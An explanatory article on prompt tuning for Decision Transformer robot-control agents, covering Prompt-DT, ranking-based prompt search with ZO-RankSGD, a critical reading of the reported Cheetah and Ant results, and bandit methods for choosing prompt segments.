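# Aligning reinforcement learning agents with human preferences by tuning their prompts

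## What does it mean to prompt a trained control agent?

Prompt tuning adapts a trained AI system by changing a short piece of its input while leaving its weights, the numbers set during training, unchanged. It comes from work on language models, where the prompt is text, or a block of adjustable numbers, placed before the user's question. Researchers have since applied it to control agents, programs that steer simulated robots, whose prompt is usually a snippet of recorded movement. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt-Tuning Decision Transformer with Preference Ranking*, proposed searching for better snippets by ranking the behaviour each one produces, and presented this as a way to guide an agent towards human preferences.

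### A cheetah that must run at a given speed

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns to act in an environment that rewards some outcomes more than others. In Half-Cheetah, a common test environment, the agent controls a simulated two-dimensional robot with two legs. According to *Half Cheetah*, the environment's documentation page in the Gymnasium software library, the agent receives a new state every 0.05 seconds, made up of 17 numbers that give the height of the body, the angles of its joints and the velocities of its parts. The agent then outputs an action, six numbers between −1 and 1 that set the torques at the thighs, shins and feet. The environment returns a single number as the reward. In the standard version, this is the forward speed minus a small penalty for large torques.

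*Prompting Decision Transformer for Few-Shot Policy Generalization* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) uses a variant called Cheetah-vel, in which the cheetah has to hold a target speed. Only the reward differs. At each step, the agent receives a penalty for the gap between its speed and the target. If the target is 2 metres per second, the penalty equals the gap, and there is no penalty for torque, a cheetah running at 1.8 gets a reward of −0.2 per step, or −20 over a hundred steps. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, which is one run from start to finish. Some works, such as *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), shrink later rewards by a discount factor before adding them, but the work on Decision Transformers described below mostly uses the plain sum. A perfect return in Cheetah-vel is zero, so −40 is much better than −140.

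The policy, here a neural network, is the rule that turns states into actions. In Cheetah-vel, none of the 17 numbers in the state gives the target speed. Two cheetahs can therefore be in the same state but need different actions, because one should run at 1 metre per second and the other at 3. The network needs some other input to distinguish the two tasks.

### Control as sequence prediction

Reinforcement learning agents usually learn by acting, often over millions of steps. In offline reinforcement learning, they instead learn from a fixed set of recorded trajectories, which are sequences of states, actions and rewards produced by other policies, good or bad. This suits settings where trial and error is expensive or dangerous, but the agent cannot test actions that are missing from the recordings.

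Many offline methods estimate how much future reward each action will bring, and these estimates tend to come out too high. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, avoided the estimates altogether. They took a transformer, the type of network behind language models, and trained it to continue trajectories much as a language model continues text. First they rewrote each trajectory as a chain of triples, one for every step $t$: the return-to-go $\hat R_t$, then the state, then the action. The return-to-go is the reward still to come before the episode ends at step $T$,

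$$\hat R_t=r_t+r_{t+1}+\dots+r_T.$$

This is easy to compute for recorded data, which include the rest of the episode. The network takes the most recent $K$ steps, with three items per step, and predicts the action that follows each state. When actions are continuous, like the cheetah's torques, training minimises the squared difference between the predicted and recorded actions.

When the agent acts for itself, its future rewards are not yet known, so the user supplies a desired return. A user might start the cheetah with a return-to-go of −10. If the first step earns −0.2, the next input is −9.8, and each later reward is subtracted in the same way. Chen and colleagues describe the desired return as "acting as a prompt for generation", so the plain Decision Transformer is already a promptable agent whose prompt is a single number.

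How much the requested return improves the agent's behavior is open to dispute. In a toy problem, Chen and colleagues trained the model only on random walks through a graph, and it produced shortest paths when asked for the highest available return. The evidence is weaker on larger problems. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists trajectory stitching, the joining of good parts from different mediocre trajectories, as the method's central limitation. *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Omori, Dong and Ross, 2025) compares it with a much cruder method, which keeps only the best trajectories and trains a small ordinary network to imitate them. On nine locomotion datasets in which the whole reward arrives at the last step, the cruder method won seven and averaged 78.2 points to the Decision Transformer's 75.4. The spread was about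 six points on either side, so it is safer to call the result a draw, but the transformer had about twice the parameters and took three times as long to train.

Their explanation is that when rewards are sparse, the return-to-go does little more than mark which recorded trajectories are good. Chen and colleagues had similarly found in their own tests that the Decision Transformer performed about as well as imitating the best-chosen subset of the data. On this account, a desired return selects among behaviours already in the data, and we might expect a longer prompt to do the same.

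### The trajectory prompt

In Cheetah-vel, a desired return cannot specify which speed the agent should run at, because a score close to zero is the right request for every target speed. *Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Advantage Weighting* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2020) posed the general problem of using recordings from many related tasks to adapt to a new one from fewer than five trajectories. Its algorithm, MACAW, adapts by taking a few further training steps on the new data, which changes the weights. Xu and colleagues worked on the same problem with the same cheetah datasets, but kept the weights fixed when adapting. Their agent, Prompt-DT, is a Decision Transformer with a fragment of a demonstration placed before its input.

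Each task has a small set of demonstrations. To build a trajectory prompt, the program draws $J$ episodes from this set at random, takes $H$ consecutive steps from each, and joins the segments end to end. The prompt has $K^*=JH$ steps, each with a return-to-go, a state and an action. The agent's own latest $K$ steps follow the prompt, with $K=20$ in the experiments. A five-step prompt therefore gives an input of $3\times(5+20)=75$ items, 15 of which are from the prompt.

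During training the prompt $\tau^*$ and the history $\tau$ always come from the same task, and every batch $\mathcal B$ mixes all the training tasks. The loss is again a squared error,

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal B|}\sum_{(\tau^*,\tau)\in\mathcal B}\big\lVert a-\pi_\theta(\tau^*,\tau)\big\rVert^2,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\pi_\theta$ for the network's predicted actions and $a$ for the recorded ones, in the prompt as well as in the history. Nothing in this formula mentions task identification. It comes about because a network that ignores the prompt has to guess an average over many target speeds, and a network that uses it makes smaller errors. Fresh random segments at each training step keep the network from overfitting to particular prompts.

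Xu and colleagues kept the prompt far shorter than an episode so that it would identify the task without containing enough to copy. At 0.05 seconds per step, five steps cover a quarter of a second, which is too little to learn running from, so that skill has to come from the weights. But forward velocity is one of the 17 numbers in the state, so even two steps from an expert already at its target speed are enough to show what that speed is.

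To test the agent on a held-out task, the experimenters give it an empty history, a target return (zero in Cheetah-vel) and a prompt from that task's demonstrations. Xu and colleagues allow for a human demonstrator, but the cheetah demonstrations are the last 20,000 steps in the training log of another reinforcement learning agent, which was trained on the same reward. The prompt therefore carries information about the reward function, and no human judgement is involved.

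Cheetah-vel has 40 target speeds between 0 and 3. Xu and colleagues trained on 35 and tested on the other five. With a five-step prompt the average return was −37.9. Two steps gave −45.3 and forty gave −34.4, so length mattered only modestly. Removing the prompt mattered a great deal. Xu and colleagues report a large margin in all five of their environments, and Hu and colleagues, who repeated the comparison in four of them, give the figures:

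| Task | Prompt and return-to-go | Prompt, no return-to-go in the history | Return-to-go, no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah-vel (hold a target speed) | −43.5 | −43.8 | −146.6 |
| Cheetah-dir (run forward or backward) | 934.6 | 933.2 | −46.2 |
| Ant-dir (run in a given compass direction) | 420.2 | 426.8 | 110.5 |
| Meta-World reach (move a robot hand to a point) | 469.8 | 447.3 | 264.1 |

When the agent has a prompt, the return-to-go in the history hardly matters in the three running tasks. It does matter in a fifth environment, Dial, where a robot arm has to reach a number on a keypad and Xu and colleagues found that the prompt alone was insufficient. The dramatic result in the Cheetah-dir row shows only that a prompt can switch the agent between two tasks it has practised, because the same two tasks are used for training and testing. The evidence on new tasks comes from Cheetah-vel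 and Ant-dir, where the new targets lie within the range of the training targets.

Xu and colleagues also varied the quality of the data. An agent trained on expert recordings did badly when its prompt came from the random actions of an untrained policy, and training on such random actions left an agent unable to benefit from an expert prompt. On ML10, a benchmark of more varied robot-arm tasks, Prompt-DT failed to generalise even with expert prompts. These results are consistent with the prompt selecting among behaviours the agent has already learned.

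Whether prompting beats retraining depends on how much data there is. When Xu and colleagues retrained a version without prompts on the same few steps used as the prompt, it did worse than Prompt-DT on every task. With batches of 1,280 samples and 100 training steps, the version without prompts reached −32 on Cheetah-vel and 470 on Ant-dir, better on both tasks than Prompt-DT with any prompt length they tried.

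### Three ways to adapt a pretrained agent

Prompt-DT uses a prompt taken unchanged from the demonstrations. Prompt tuning searches for the prompt with which the frozen agent scores best on some measure. The tuned prompt may no longer correspond to any movement the robot could make, in which case it is a soft prompt, a set of freely adjustable numbers.

Full fine-tuning resumes training and updates all the weights. Low-rank updating freezes each chosen weight matrix $W$ and learns a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer uses $W+BA$. The networks of Xu and colleagues are 128 units wide. A 128-by-128 matrix has 16,384 entries, while a rank-4 correction has $2\times128\times4=1{,}024$. A five-step cheetah prompt has only 120 numbers, since each step consists of one return-to-go, 17 state values and six torques. Hu and colleagues report that their method tunes about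 0.03% of the parameters.

| Method | What changes | What to store for each user | What feedback it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Every weight | A complete copy of the network | Demonstrations, rewards or preferences, in a form that yields a gradient for the weights; small samples may not suffice |
| Low-rank updates | A small correction to chosen weight matrices | The thin matrices | The same kinds, with far fewer numbers to fit |
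| Prompt tuning | The input only | The prompt | The same kinds; with gradient-free search, an ordering of candidate behaviours is enough |

The last column shows why prompt tuning is of interest for learning from preferences. In their usual form, the first two methods need access to the inside of the network to compute a gradient, which gives how each weight should change to improve the score. A search over prompts can work without that access. It runs the agent with several candidate prompts, ranks the resulting behaviours, and moves towards the better prompts. The ranking comes from a ranking oracle, which can be a reward function, a loss function or a person. A full ranking of ten candidates carries at most 22 bits of information, which is very little for tuning a million weights but more useful for tuning a prompt of 120 numbers.

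### Preferences as comparisons

People find it easier to say which of two clips of a running robot is better than to give the robot a consistent score out of ten. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) built a training method on this observation in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Their raters watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose one, declared a tie, or said that they could not tell. They typically took three to five seconds to answer. In the cheetah task, they were told that the robot should move to the right as fast as possible.

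A comparison becomes a number: *PrefMoE* (2026), for example, records 1 or 0 for a preference and 0.5 for a tie. To get from such labels to a reward, researchers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each item has a hidden strength, and that a judge picks one item over another with a probability equal to its share of their combined strength. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, shows the usual step of writing strength as the exponential of a score. If $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the summed rewards of clips A and B, then

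$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A}+e^{R_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_A-R_B)}}.$$

Two cheetah clips each last 1.5 seconds, or 30 steps, and the target speed is 2 metres per second. In clip A the speed is off by 0.10 at every step, so $R_A=-3.0$. In clip B it is off by 0.15, so $R_B=-4.5$. The difference is 1.5, and the model predicts that a person will choose A with probability $1/(1+e^{-1.5})\approx0.82$. Adding the same amount to both sums doesn't change this probability, because it depends only on their difference. Doubling both sums raises it to 0.95, so the scale of the reward represents how reliably people notice a difference. In practice, the labels are known and the reward function is not, so the program adjusts the reward function until its predicted probabilities fit the labels. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which would lower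 0.82 to 0.79.

The label can come from a person, a model or a script. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, a model that processes images and text provides the labels. More often, researchers use scripted labels, for which a program looks up the true returns and marks the higher one as preferred. Christiano and colleagues tested both human and scripted labels on simulated robots. Depending on the task, human labels were between half as efficient as scripted ones and equally efficient, except on the ant, where human labels did clearly better. Scripted labels are inexpensive and allow exact scoring, but they can only recover a reward function that somebody has already written down.

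### Two claims to keep apart

A paper on prompting an agent may claim that the prompt improves performance on a task, and may also claim that it makes the agent do what people want. Returns on held-out tasks can settle the first claim, and for Prompt-DT they largely do. Hu and colleagues assume the two are connected, writing that they "consider human preference as aligning with the goal of maximizing rewards". They measure the reward per episode and list work with a human in the loop as future work.

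The return is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want. It seems a safe proxy for a cheetah with a target speed, since people want a speed and the reward measures speed. But the work of Christiano and colleagues shows two ways the return can differ from human judgement. The standard robot rewards include a penalty for torque, which nobody can see in a video, and the researchers removed it because it represented human preferences badly. They also trained a cheetah to run on one leg, using 800 comparisons in under an hour. The standard reward measures only speed and torque, so it has no term for the number of legs used.

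## How can a ranking of behaviours improve a prompt?

Prompt-DT uses an unchanged segment of a demonstration as its prompt. Hu and colleagues' method, Prompt-Tuning DT, starts from the same kind of segment and searches for better values for the numbers in it by ranking slightly altered copies.

A ranking contains no scores, so the method steers its search with ZO-RankSGD, an algorithm for problems where the only feedback is a ranking. Tang, Rybin and Chang (2023) designed it with human judges in mind and described it in *Zeroth-Order Optimization Meets Human Feedback*. "ZO" stands for zeroth-order, which means that the algorithm needs no gradient.

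### One round of the search

The program first writes the prompt as one long list of numbers. The list starts with the return-to-go, state and action of the first step, followed by those of the second step, and so on.

A five-step cheetah prompt becomes a list of 120 numbers. The search adds the same kind of noise to every number, whether it is a joint angle, a torque or a return-to-go, and nothing ensures that the altered prompt is physically possible.

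One round then runs as follows, with $x$ as the current prompt and $f$ as the score, where lower is better:

1. The program draws $m$ lists of random noise, $\xi_1,\dots,\xi_m$, each as long as the prompt, from a standard normal distribution. It adds a small multiple of each to the prompt, which gives $m$ candidates $x+\mu\xi_i$.
2. The ranking oracle puts the candidates in order.
3. The program breaks the ranking into pairs $(i,j)$ in which candidate $i$ is better than candidate $j$.
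4. For each pair it subtracts the better candidate's noise from the worse candidate's noise. It then averages these differences over all the pairs:
$$g=\frac{1}{|\mathcal E|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal E}(\xi_j-\xi_i).$$
5. The average points from better to worse, so the program moves the prompt the opposite way, to $x-\eta g$, where $\eta$ is the step size.

Tang and colleagues describe the pairs as a graph, with an arrow from each candidate to every candidate that ranks below it. $\mathcal E$ is the set of arrows and $|\mathcal E|$ is their number. If the oracle orders only the best $k$ of the $m$ candidates, the graph has $km-k(k+1)/2$ arrows. Hu and colleagues order all 15 of their candidates, so each ranking yields 105 pairs.

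### An example with two numbers

Suppose that a prompt has only two numbers, currently (0.5, 1.0). The program draws the noise vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and the oracle ranks the candidates made from them first, last and middle. There are three pairs:

| Pair | Worse minus better | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| First and middle | (−1, −1) − (1, 0) | (−2, −1) |
| First and last | (0, 1) − (1, 0) | (−1, 1) |
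| Middle and last | (0, 1) − (−1, −1) | (1, 2) |

The differences add up to (−2, 2), so their average is $g=(-\tfrac23,\tfrac23)$. With a step size of 0.1, the new prompt is

$$(0.5,\,1.0)-0.1\times(-\tfrac23,\,\tfrac23)\approx(0.567,\,0.933).$$

The first number has gone up and the second has gone down, which takes the prompt towards the winner and away from the loser.

The middle candidate has no effect on the result. Its noise enters the sum once with a plus sign, as the worse half of a pair, and once with a minus sign, as the better half:

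$$(\xi_{\text{mid}}-\xi_{\text{first}})+(\xi_{\text{last}}-\xi_{\text{first}})+(\xi_{\text{last}}-\xi_{\text{mid}})=2\,(\xi_{\text{last}}-\xi_{\text{first}}).$$

If the second-ranked candidate's noise had been (40, −7) and it had still ranked second, the step would have been the same. So with three candidates, a ranker only has to pick the best and the worst.

The same cancelling happens in longer rankings. Tang and colleagues show that in a full ranking of $m$ candidates, the $j$-th candidate's noise gets a weight of $2j-m-1$ before the division by $|\mathcal E|$. With 15 candidates, the weights run from −14 for the best to +14 for the worst in steps of two, and the eighth candidate gets zero. The best and worst candidates therefore count most, and mixing up the seventh and eighth places does little harm.

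### Why the average points the right way

In the simplest case, the score near the current prompt changes like height on an even slope, and the better of any two candidates is always further downhill. Subtracting the better candidate from the worse one therefore gives a difference with some uphill component. The sideways component is random and tends to cancel when the differences are averaged over many pairs, so subtracting the average from the prompt moves it downhill.

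Real slopes curve, and Tang and colleagues prove that the argument survives this. For the estimate $\hat g$ from a single pair, they show that

$$\langle\nabla f(x),\,\mathbb E[\hat g]\rangle\;\ge\;\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert-C_d\,\mu L.$$

The left side measures how closely the average estimate agrees with the gradient $\nabla f$, the direction of steepest ascent. $L$ limits how quickly the slope can change, and the constant $C_d$ depends only on the number of coordinates $d$. The last term accounts for the error caused by curvature. It shrinks as the noise size $\mu$ shrinks, because a curved surface is nearly flat over short distances.

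From this they derive a guarantee for the whole search. With suitable choices of $\eta$ and $\mu$, the gentlest slope that the search meets in $T$ rounds satisfies

$$\mathbb E\Big[\min_{t\le T}\lVert\nabla f(x_{t-1})\rVert\Big]=O\!\left(\sqrt{d/T}\right).$$

Halving this bound takes four times as many rounds, and a prompt with twice as many numbers needs twice as many rounds for the same bound. The guarantee covers only the slope, which can be zero at the bottom of a shallow dip as well as at the lowest point, so the search may settle on a mediocre prompt.

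The proof assumes a smooth score and a ranker who makes no mistakes. Prompt-Tuning DT does not quite meet either condition, because its network uses ReLU units, whose slope jumps at zero, and a return measured over a few runs only estimates the true average. These departures may not matter much in practice. Tang and colleagues added random errors to the scores of two mathematical test functions before ranking them. Compared with an algorithm that used the noisy scores directly, theirs did about as well on one function and better on the other. They have no theory of ranking errors yet, and human errors may not be random.

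The amount one ranking reveals depends on what the ranker does. The table uses the weights above to calculate this roughly for a prompt of 120 numbers, assuming an even slope and a ranker that makes no errors. The last column divides the useful downhill part of the estimate by the typical size of its random sideways part.

| What the ranker does | Pairs obtained | Useful part ÷ random part |
|---|---|---|
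| Compares two candidates | 1 | 0.07 |
| Picks the best of 15 | 14 | 0.16 |
| Orders the best 5 of 15 | 60 | 0.27 |
| Orders all 15 | 105 | 0.32 |

Even a full ranking of 15 candidates gives an estimate whose random part is three times as large as its useful part. The method works because, over many rounds, the useful parts add up and the random parts largely cancel. The table also shows that a ranker can sort just the top five candidates and lose only about a sixth of the quality.

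The number of pairs is a poor guide to the quality of an estimate. In one experiment, Tang and colleagues found that fully ranking ten candidates, which gives 45 pairs, worked better than picking the best of a hundred, which gives 99. All 99 pairs share the same winner, so the noise in that winner affects every pair.

### What did the ranking in the experiments

Hu and colleagues tried two ranking functions. The offline version uses recordings from the target task. It gives the frozen agent a candidate prompt together with stretches of recorded history, and compares the actions that the agent predicts with the actions in the recording:

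$$f(x)=\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\mathcal P}\left[\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(a_t-\pi(x,\tau_t)\big)^2\right],$$

where $\mathcal P$ is the set of recordings. This is the loss from pretraining, except that the prompt now varies and the weights do not. The robot never moves during this kind of tuning, so the oracle ranks prediction errors and no behaviour as such.

The online version ranks behaviour by running the agent in a simulator with each candidate prompt and adding up the rewards to get the return. The algorithm minimises $f(x)$, so $f(x)$ is the negative of the return.

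Both versions compute an exact score for every candidate, rank the candidates by score, and then discard the scores. A program could instead use the scores directly, and for the offline loss it could even compute a gradient with respect to the prompt. But discarding the scores lets the experiments test whether an ordering alone contains enough information to tune a prompt. Tang and colleagues had already found encouraging signs that an ordering can be enough on three simulated robots, including Half-Cheetah. Their algorithm received only the order of five candidates at a time and did about as well as an otherwise similar one that received the five returns. The policies were linear rules with between 18 and 108 adjustable numbers, so the largest was close to a cheetah prompt in size.

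Hu and colleagues did not test whether a person's ranking would work equally well. They ranked nothing by hand, although their wording can obscure this. The appendix, for example, refers to calls to the simulator's reward function as "human preference ranking oracle queries". A person could do the ranking in the online version by watching the runs. The offline version would require judging lists of torque errors by eye, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that.

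### Small gains on four tasks

For their main test, Hu and colleagues took over four tasks from Xu and colleagues' work on Prompt-DT. They pretrained a Prompt-DT agent and then either left it alone, updated all its weights, or tuned its five-step prompt with one of the two ranking functions. The scores are returns on the test tasks, with the spread over three random seeds:

| Task | Untuned prompt | Full fine-tuning | Prompt tuned offline | Prompt tuned online |
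|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah-dir | 934.6 ± 4.4 | 936.9 ± 4.8 | 941.5 ± 3.2 | 940.8 ± 2.3 |
| Cheetah-vel | −43.5 ± 3.4 | −40.1 ± 3.8 | −39.5 ± 3.7 | −39.5 ± 3.3 |
| Ant-dir | 420.2 ± 5.1 | 425.2 ± 8.6 | 427.9 ± 4.3 | 426.2 ± 4.7 |
| Meta-World reach | 469.8 ± 29.9 | 478.1 ± 27.8 | 472.5 ± 29.0 | 472.2 ± 29.3 |
| Average | 445.3 | 450.0 | 450.3 | 449.9 |

(The four scores for offline tuning actually average 450.6, which changes nothing of substance.)

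Tuning the prompt and full fine-tuning each raise the average by about 1%, but the average isn't very meaningful because it combines returns on unrelated scales. On individual tasks, the gains are about as large as the spread or smaller. The clearest gain is on Cheetah-dir, where offline tuning adds 6.9 points. If the spreads are standard deviations over independent runs, this is about 2.2 standard errors, short of the roughly 2.8 that a conventional significance test would require with three runs on each side. Cheetah-dir is also the weakest test of adaptation, because the agent trained on both of its test tasks. On Meta-World reach, the gain is less than a tenth of the spread.

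A second experiment, which varied the length of the prompt, gives better evidence of a real effect. Hu and colleagues compared tuned and untuned prompts of two, five and ten steps on all four tasks, and the tuned prompt scored higher in all twelve comparisons, which would rarely happen by chance alone. But the gains are small compared with the effect of changing the prompt's length. On Cheetah-dir, an untuned prompt of two steps scores 939.9, so shortening the prompt achieves most of what tuning does. On Ant-dir, going from five steps to ten lowers an untuned agent's score by 31 points, and tuning the longer prompt recovers fewer than five of them.

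The result is better described as a tie with full fine-tuning than as a win, and the fine-tuned agent may not have been a strong baseline. Xu and colleagues retrained an agent without prompts on batches of 1,280 samples, and it did considerably better on Cheetah-vel and Ant-dir than any agent in the table above, although the two set-ups may differ in other ways.

The tie is more impressive because the method changes so few parameters. If the 120 numbers in a cheetah prompt are about 0.03% of the parameters, the whole network has roughly 400,000, which fits the three narrow layers that Hu and colleagues describe. A complete copy takes up less than two megabytes, so there is little reason not to store one for each user. The storage saving would matter for much larger agents, but Hu and colleagues say they have not tested larger agents or more complex environments.

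### Tuning a mediocre agent on expert data

Hu and colleagues also asked whether a little expert data could improve an agent that had learned from mediocre recordings. They used D4RL, a public collection of datasets for offline reinforcement learning. The agent learned from "medium" recordings, which come from a policy about a third as good as an expert. They then tuned it on fewer than 256 expert samples of the same task. A score of 0 stands for random actions and 100 for an expert:

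| Task | CQL | Decision Transformer | Untuned prompt | Full fine-tuning | Prompt tuned offline | Prompt tuned online |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 44.4 | 42.6 ± 0.1 | 42.5 ± 0.0 | 42.7 ± 0.1 | 42.7 ± 0.1 | 42.6 ± 0.2 |
| Hopper | 58.0 | 67.6 ± 1.0 | 68.9 ± 1.6 | 71.1 ± 1.7 | 70.4 ± 2.0 | 69.7 ± 2.3 |
| Walker | 79.2 | 74.0 ± 1.4 | 74.6 ± 2.7 | 75.7 ± 1.5 | 76.3 ± 1.7 | 76.2 ± 1.3 |
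| Average | 60.5 | 61.6 | 62.0 | 63.2 | 63.1 | 62.8 |

Tuning the prompt offline adds 1.1 points on average, while the untuned agent trails an expert by 38 points. On HalfCheetah, where the agent scores less than half as much as an expert, tuning changes the score by 0.2 points. Full fine-tuning does no better, so we can't tell from the table whether the obstacle is the prompt, the small amount of expert data or the tuning procedure. CQL, an older method that learns cautious estimates of future reward, beats every version of the transformer on two of the three tasks without any expert data.

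### How much data, and from which starting point

The evidence for the abstract's claim of an advantage "in low-data scenarios" comes from a separate experiment in which Hu and colleagues limited the tuning data. With 32 to 256 samples, the agent with the tuned prompt did better than the fully fine-tuned one on all four tasks, though the gap narrowed as the data grew. The table of four tasks does not test this claim, because for those scores they gave every method the full training log of another agent that had practised the target task.

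In every environment, scores dipped at some point as the number of samples rose, which the paper attributes to bad samples having a large effect in a small set. Full fine-tuning may also have done poorly simply because its training steps were too large for the amount of data. In Cheetah-vel, its return fell below −120 early on, most of the way to the −146.6 of an agent with no prompt, and then slowly recovered, a pattern that often comes from overly large steps. A more careful fine-tuning procedure might have narrowed the gap.

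Another experiment on Cheetah-vel separated the quality of the starting prompt from the quality of the tuning data. Hu and colleagues took the last, middle and first 256 trajectories from another agent's training log and called them expert, medium and random. They drew both the starting prompts and the tuning data from these sets:

| Tuning data | Full fine-tuning, expert prompt | Full fine-tuning, medium prompt | Full fine-tuning, random prompt | Prompt tuning, expert prompt | Prompt tuning, medium prompt | Prompt tuning, random prompt |
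|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | −42.7 ± 5.9 | −42.6 ± 3.7 | −49.7 ± 11.0 | −42.1 ± 1.3 | −42.7 ± 6.3 | −49.9 ± 1.6 |
| Medium | −48.1 ± 4.2 | −53.9 ± 2.6 | −50.0 ± 3.9 | −41.4 ± 0.8 | −42.9 ± 5.6 | −50.3 ± 1.9 |
| Random | −51.0 ± 6.9 | −55.3 ± 8.2 | −61.4 ± 3.4 | −41.2 ± 0.8 | −42.1 ± 6.3 | −50.4 ± 1.9 |

The result of prompt tuning depends heavily on the starting prompt. Whichever data it uses, the search ends between −41 and −42 from an expert prompt and at about −50 from a random one. This difference of eight or nine points is twice the gain from tuning in the main test. Hu and colleagues suggest that a limited number of rankings cannot move a prompt very far. This agrees with the mathematics, since ZO-RankSGD is a local search that is guaranteed only to reach a point where the slope is zero. This is an awkward limitation for users, because the method works best when someone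 already has a good demonstration of the desired behaviour.

The quality of the tuning data, by contrast, has little effect on prompt tuning, while full fine-tuning does much worse with poor data. This robustness is useful, but the figures are a little strange. Starting from an expert prompt, the agent scored −41.2 after tuning on a beginner's clumsy movements and −42.1 after tuning on an expert's. The offline ranking function favours prompts that help predict the recorded actions, so we might expect a beginner's recordings to make the agent worse.

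One explanation is that the recordings include returns-to-go, so the network can attribute clumsy actions to a low return-to-go and still infer from the recordings which speed the task requires. Another possibility is that the search barely changed the prompt. The published settings give no value for the noise size $\mu$, and they list a learning rate of 0.0001 without making clear whether it applies to pretraining or to the prompt search, which anyone repeating the experiment would need to know. If 0.0001 is the step size of the search, 200 rounds would typically change a number in the prompt by no more than about 0.02, even if every ranking depended on that number alone. But Hu and colleagues published heat maps of prompts before and after tuning and report large differences in some of the numbers, so the listed rate may belong to pretraining.

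*Prompt Tuning with Diffusion for Few-Shot Pre-trained Policy Generalization* (2024), a follow-up by the same lead author, mainly addresses the dependence on the starting prompt. Hu, Zhao and colleagues tried several prompt-tuning methods on Cheetah-vel and found that none could easily bring a random prompt up to the level of an expert one. They therefore train a second network to generate prompts from random noise. This training uses gradients of the imitation error instead of a ranking oracle, so the method no longer has a step where a person could provide the ranking. *Prompt Tuning Decision Transformers with Structured and Scalable Bandits* also moves away from random changes to a single prompt, using a method that learns to assemble prompts from the demonstrations. Prompt-Tuning DT is now used mainly as a baseline, for example in *Pre-trained Language Models Improve the Few-shot Prompt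 Ability of Decision Transformer* (2024).

### What a human ranker would have to do

Hu and colleagues write that their method needs only a small number of calls to the ranking oracle. They plot the progress of online tuning as a first indication of how many rankings a person would have to supply, but they don't state a total in the text. Their published settings for online tuning list at most 20 iterations, with 10 steps per iteration and 15 candidates per ranking. If every step needs a new ranking, tuning for one task and one person's preference takes up to 200 rankings and 3,000 candidate behaviours. If the ten steps of an iteration share a ranking, it takes up to 20 rankings and 300 candidates. The higher figure is the more natural reading, because the published algorithm ranks a new batch before each step.

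A person may need 41 comparisons or more to rank 15 video clips, because there are about 1.3 trillion possible orders and each comparison can at best halve the number that remain. In a study by Christiano and colleagues, raters took three to five seconds to compare two short clips. At that speed, one ranking takes between two and three and a half minutes, and 200 rankings take roughly 7 to 11 hours. Twenty rankings would take about an hour and some 820 comparisons, which is about what Christiano and colleagues needed to train a cheetah to run on one leg. The cheetah learned that behaviour from scratch, whereas prompt tuning makes small adjustments to an agent that can already run.

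A full ranking may also be the wrong thing to ask of people. Its 105 pairs overlap heavily, and 41 separate comparisons, each between two fresh candidates, would give a more accurate estimate of the direction. By the rough calculation used earlier, the ratio of useful part to random part would be 0.47, compared with 0.32 for the ranking. But the separate comparisons would need 82 runs of the robot, while the ranking needs 15. Tang and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they tested their algorithm against SCOBO, an earlier one that uses independent comparisons. Ranking five candidates gave better results than four independent comparisons but worse results than ten. Rankings therefore make sense when robot runs are the main constraint, and separate pairs look better when a person's time is.

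Tang and colleagues ran one experiment with human rankings, on pictures. They kept an image generator fixed and adjusted the random numbers it starts from, of which they report 576. In each round they looked at six images and, depending on the stage of the search, either ranked as many of the best as they liked or picked their favourite. They stopped after 10 to 20 rounds, or 60 to 120 images, compared with the 3,000 candidates estimated above. The examples they show have better hands and more accurate details than the originals. This is weak evidence of improvement, because the researchers ranked the images themselves and presented selected results without independent judges. The experiment does show that one person could supply enough judgements in a sitting to run a search of this kind.

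A person can take in six pictures at a glance and see small differences between them. Tang and colleagues advise keeping the noise $\mu$ as small as possible while people can still tell the candidates apart. This could be hard with a running robot. In Cheetah-vel, tuning improved the return by 4 points. Over an episode of 200 steps, for example, that would be an average improvement of 0.02 metres per second in how closely the cheetah keeps to its target speed. Someone watching video probably couldn't rank runs that differ by so little, though a simulator can. More noise would make the differences easier to see, but it would also increase the error term $C_d\,\mu L$ and make each ranking a less reliable guide to how to change the prompt.

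## Is it better to choose a demonstration or to alter one?

Prompt-Tuning DT uses all its rankings to alter one randomly chosen segment of a demonstration. Yet on Cheetah-vel, Hu and colleagues' results depended more on the quality of the starting segment than on the tuning. It may therefore be better to use the robot's runs to find a good segment and then leave it unaltered. A third option is to learn the prompt by gradient descent as a block of free numbers, without keeping the format of a demonstration.

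In the most direct comparison, choosing a demonstration works better than altering one, as long as there are several to choose from and a simulator to try them in.

### Choosing segments with a bandit

Rietz, Smirnov and colleagues treated the choice of segments as a bandit problem in *Prompt-Tuning Bandits* (2025) and tried the method on a toy navigation task. They extended it to simulated robots in *Prompt Tuning Decision Transformers with Structured and Scalable Bandits* (2025).

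The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits. A gambler faces a row of machines (the arms) whose average payouts are unknown. Each coin spent testing a new machine can't be spent on the one that looks best so far.

If every possible prompt were an arm, there would be too many to try. With 100 segments in the demonstrations and three slots in the prompt, for example, there are $100^3=1{,}000{,}000$ possible prompts, but the experiments allow only 250 runs of the robot.

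The researchers instead give each slot its own small neural network, called a reward model. It predicts the agent's return when a given segment sits in that slot. (They call each slot an arm, but in the gambler's terms each slot is a separate row of machines and the segments are the arms.) One round works like this:

1. Each reward model predicts a return for every segment.
2. The program fills each slot with the segment that has the highest prediction for it, or sometimes with another segment in order to explore.
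3. The frozen agent runs for one episode with this prompt. Its return is the bandit's reward.
4. The program retrains every reward model on all the runs so far.

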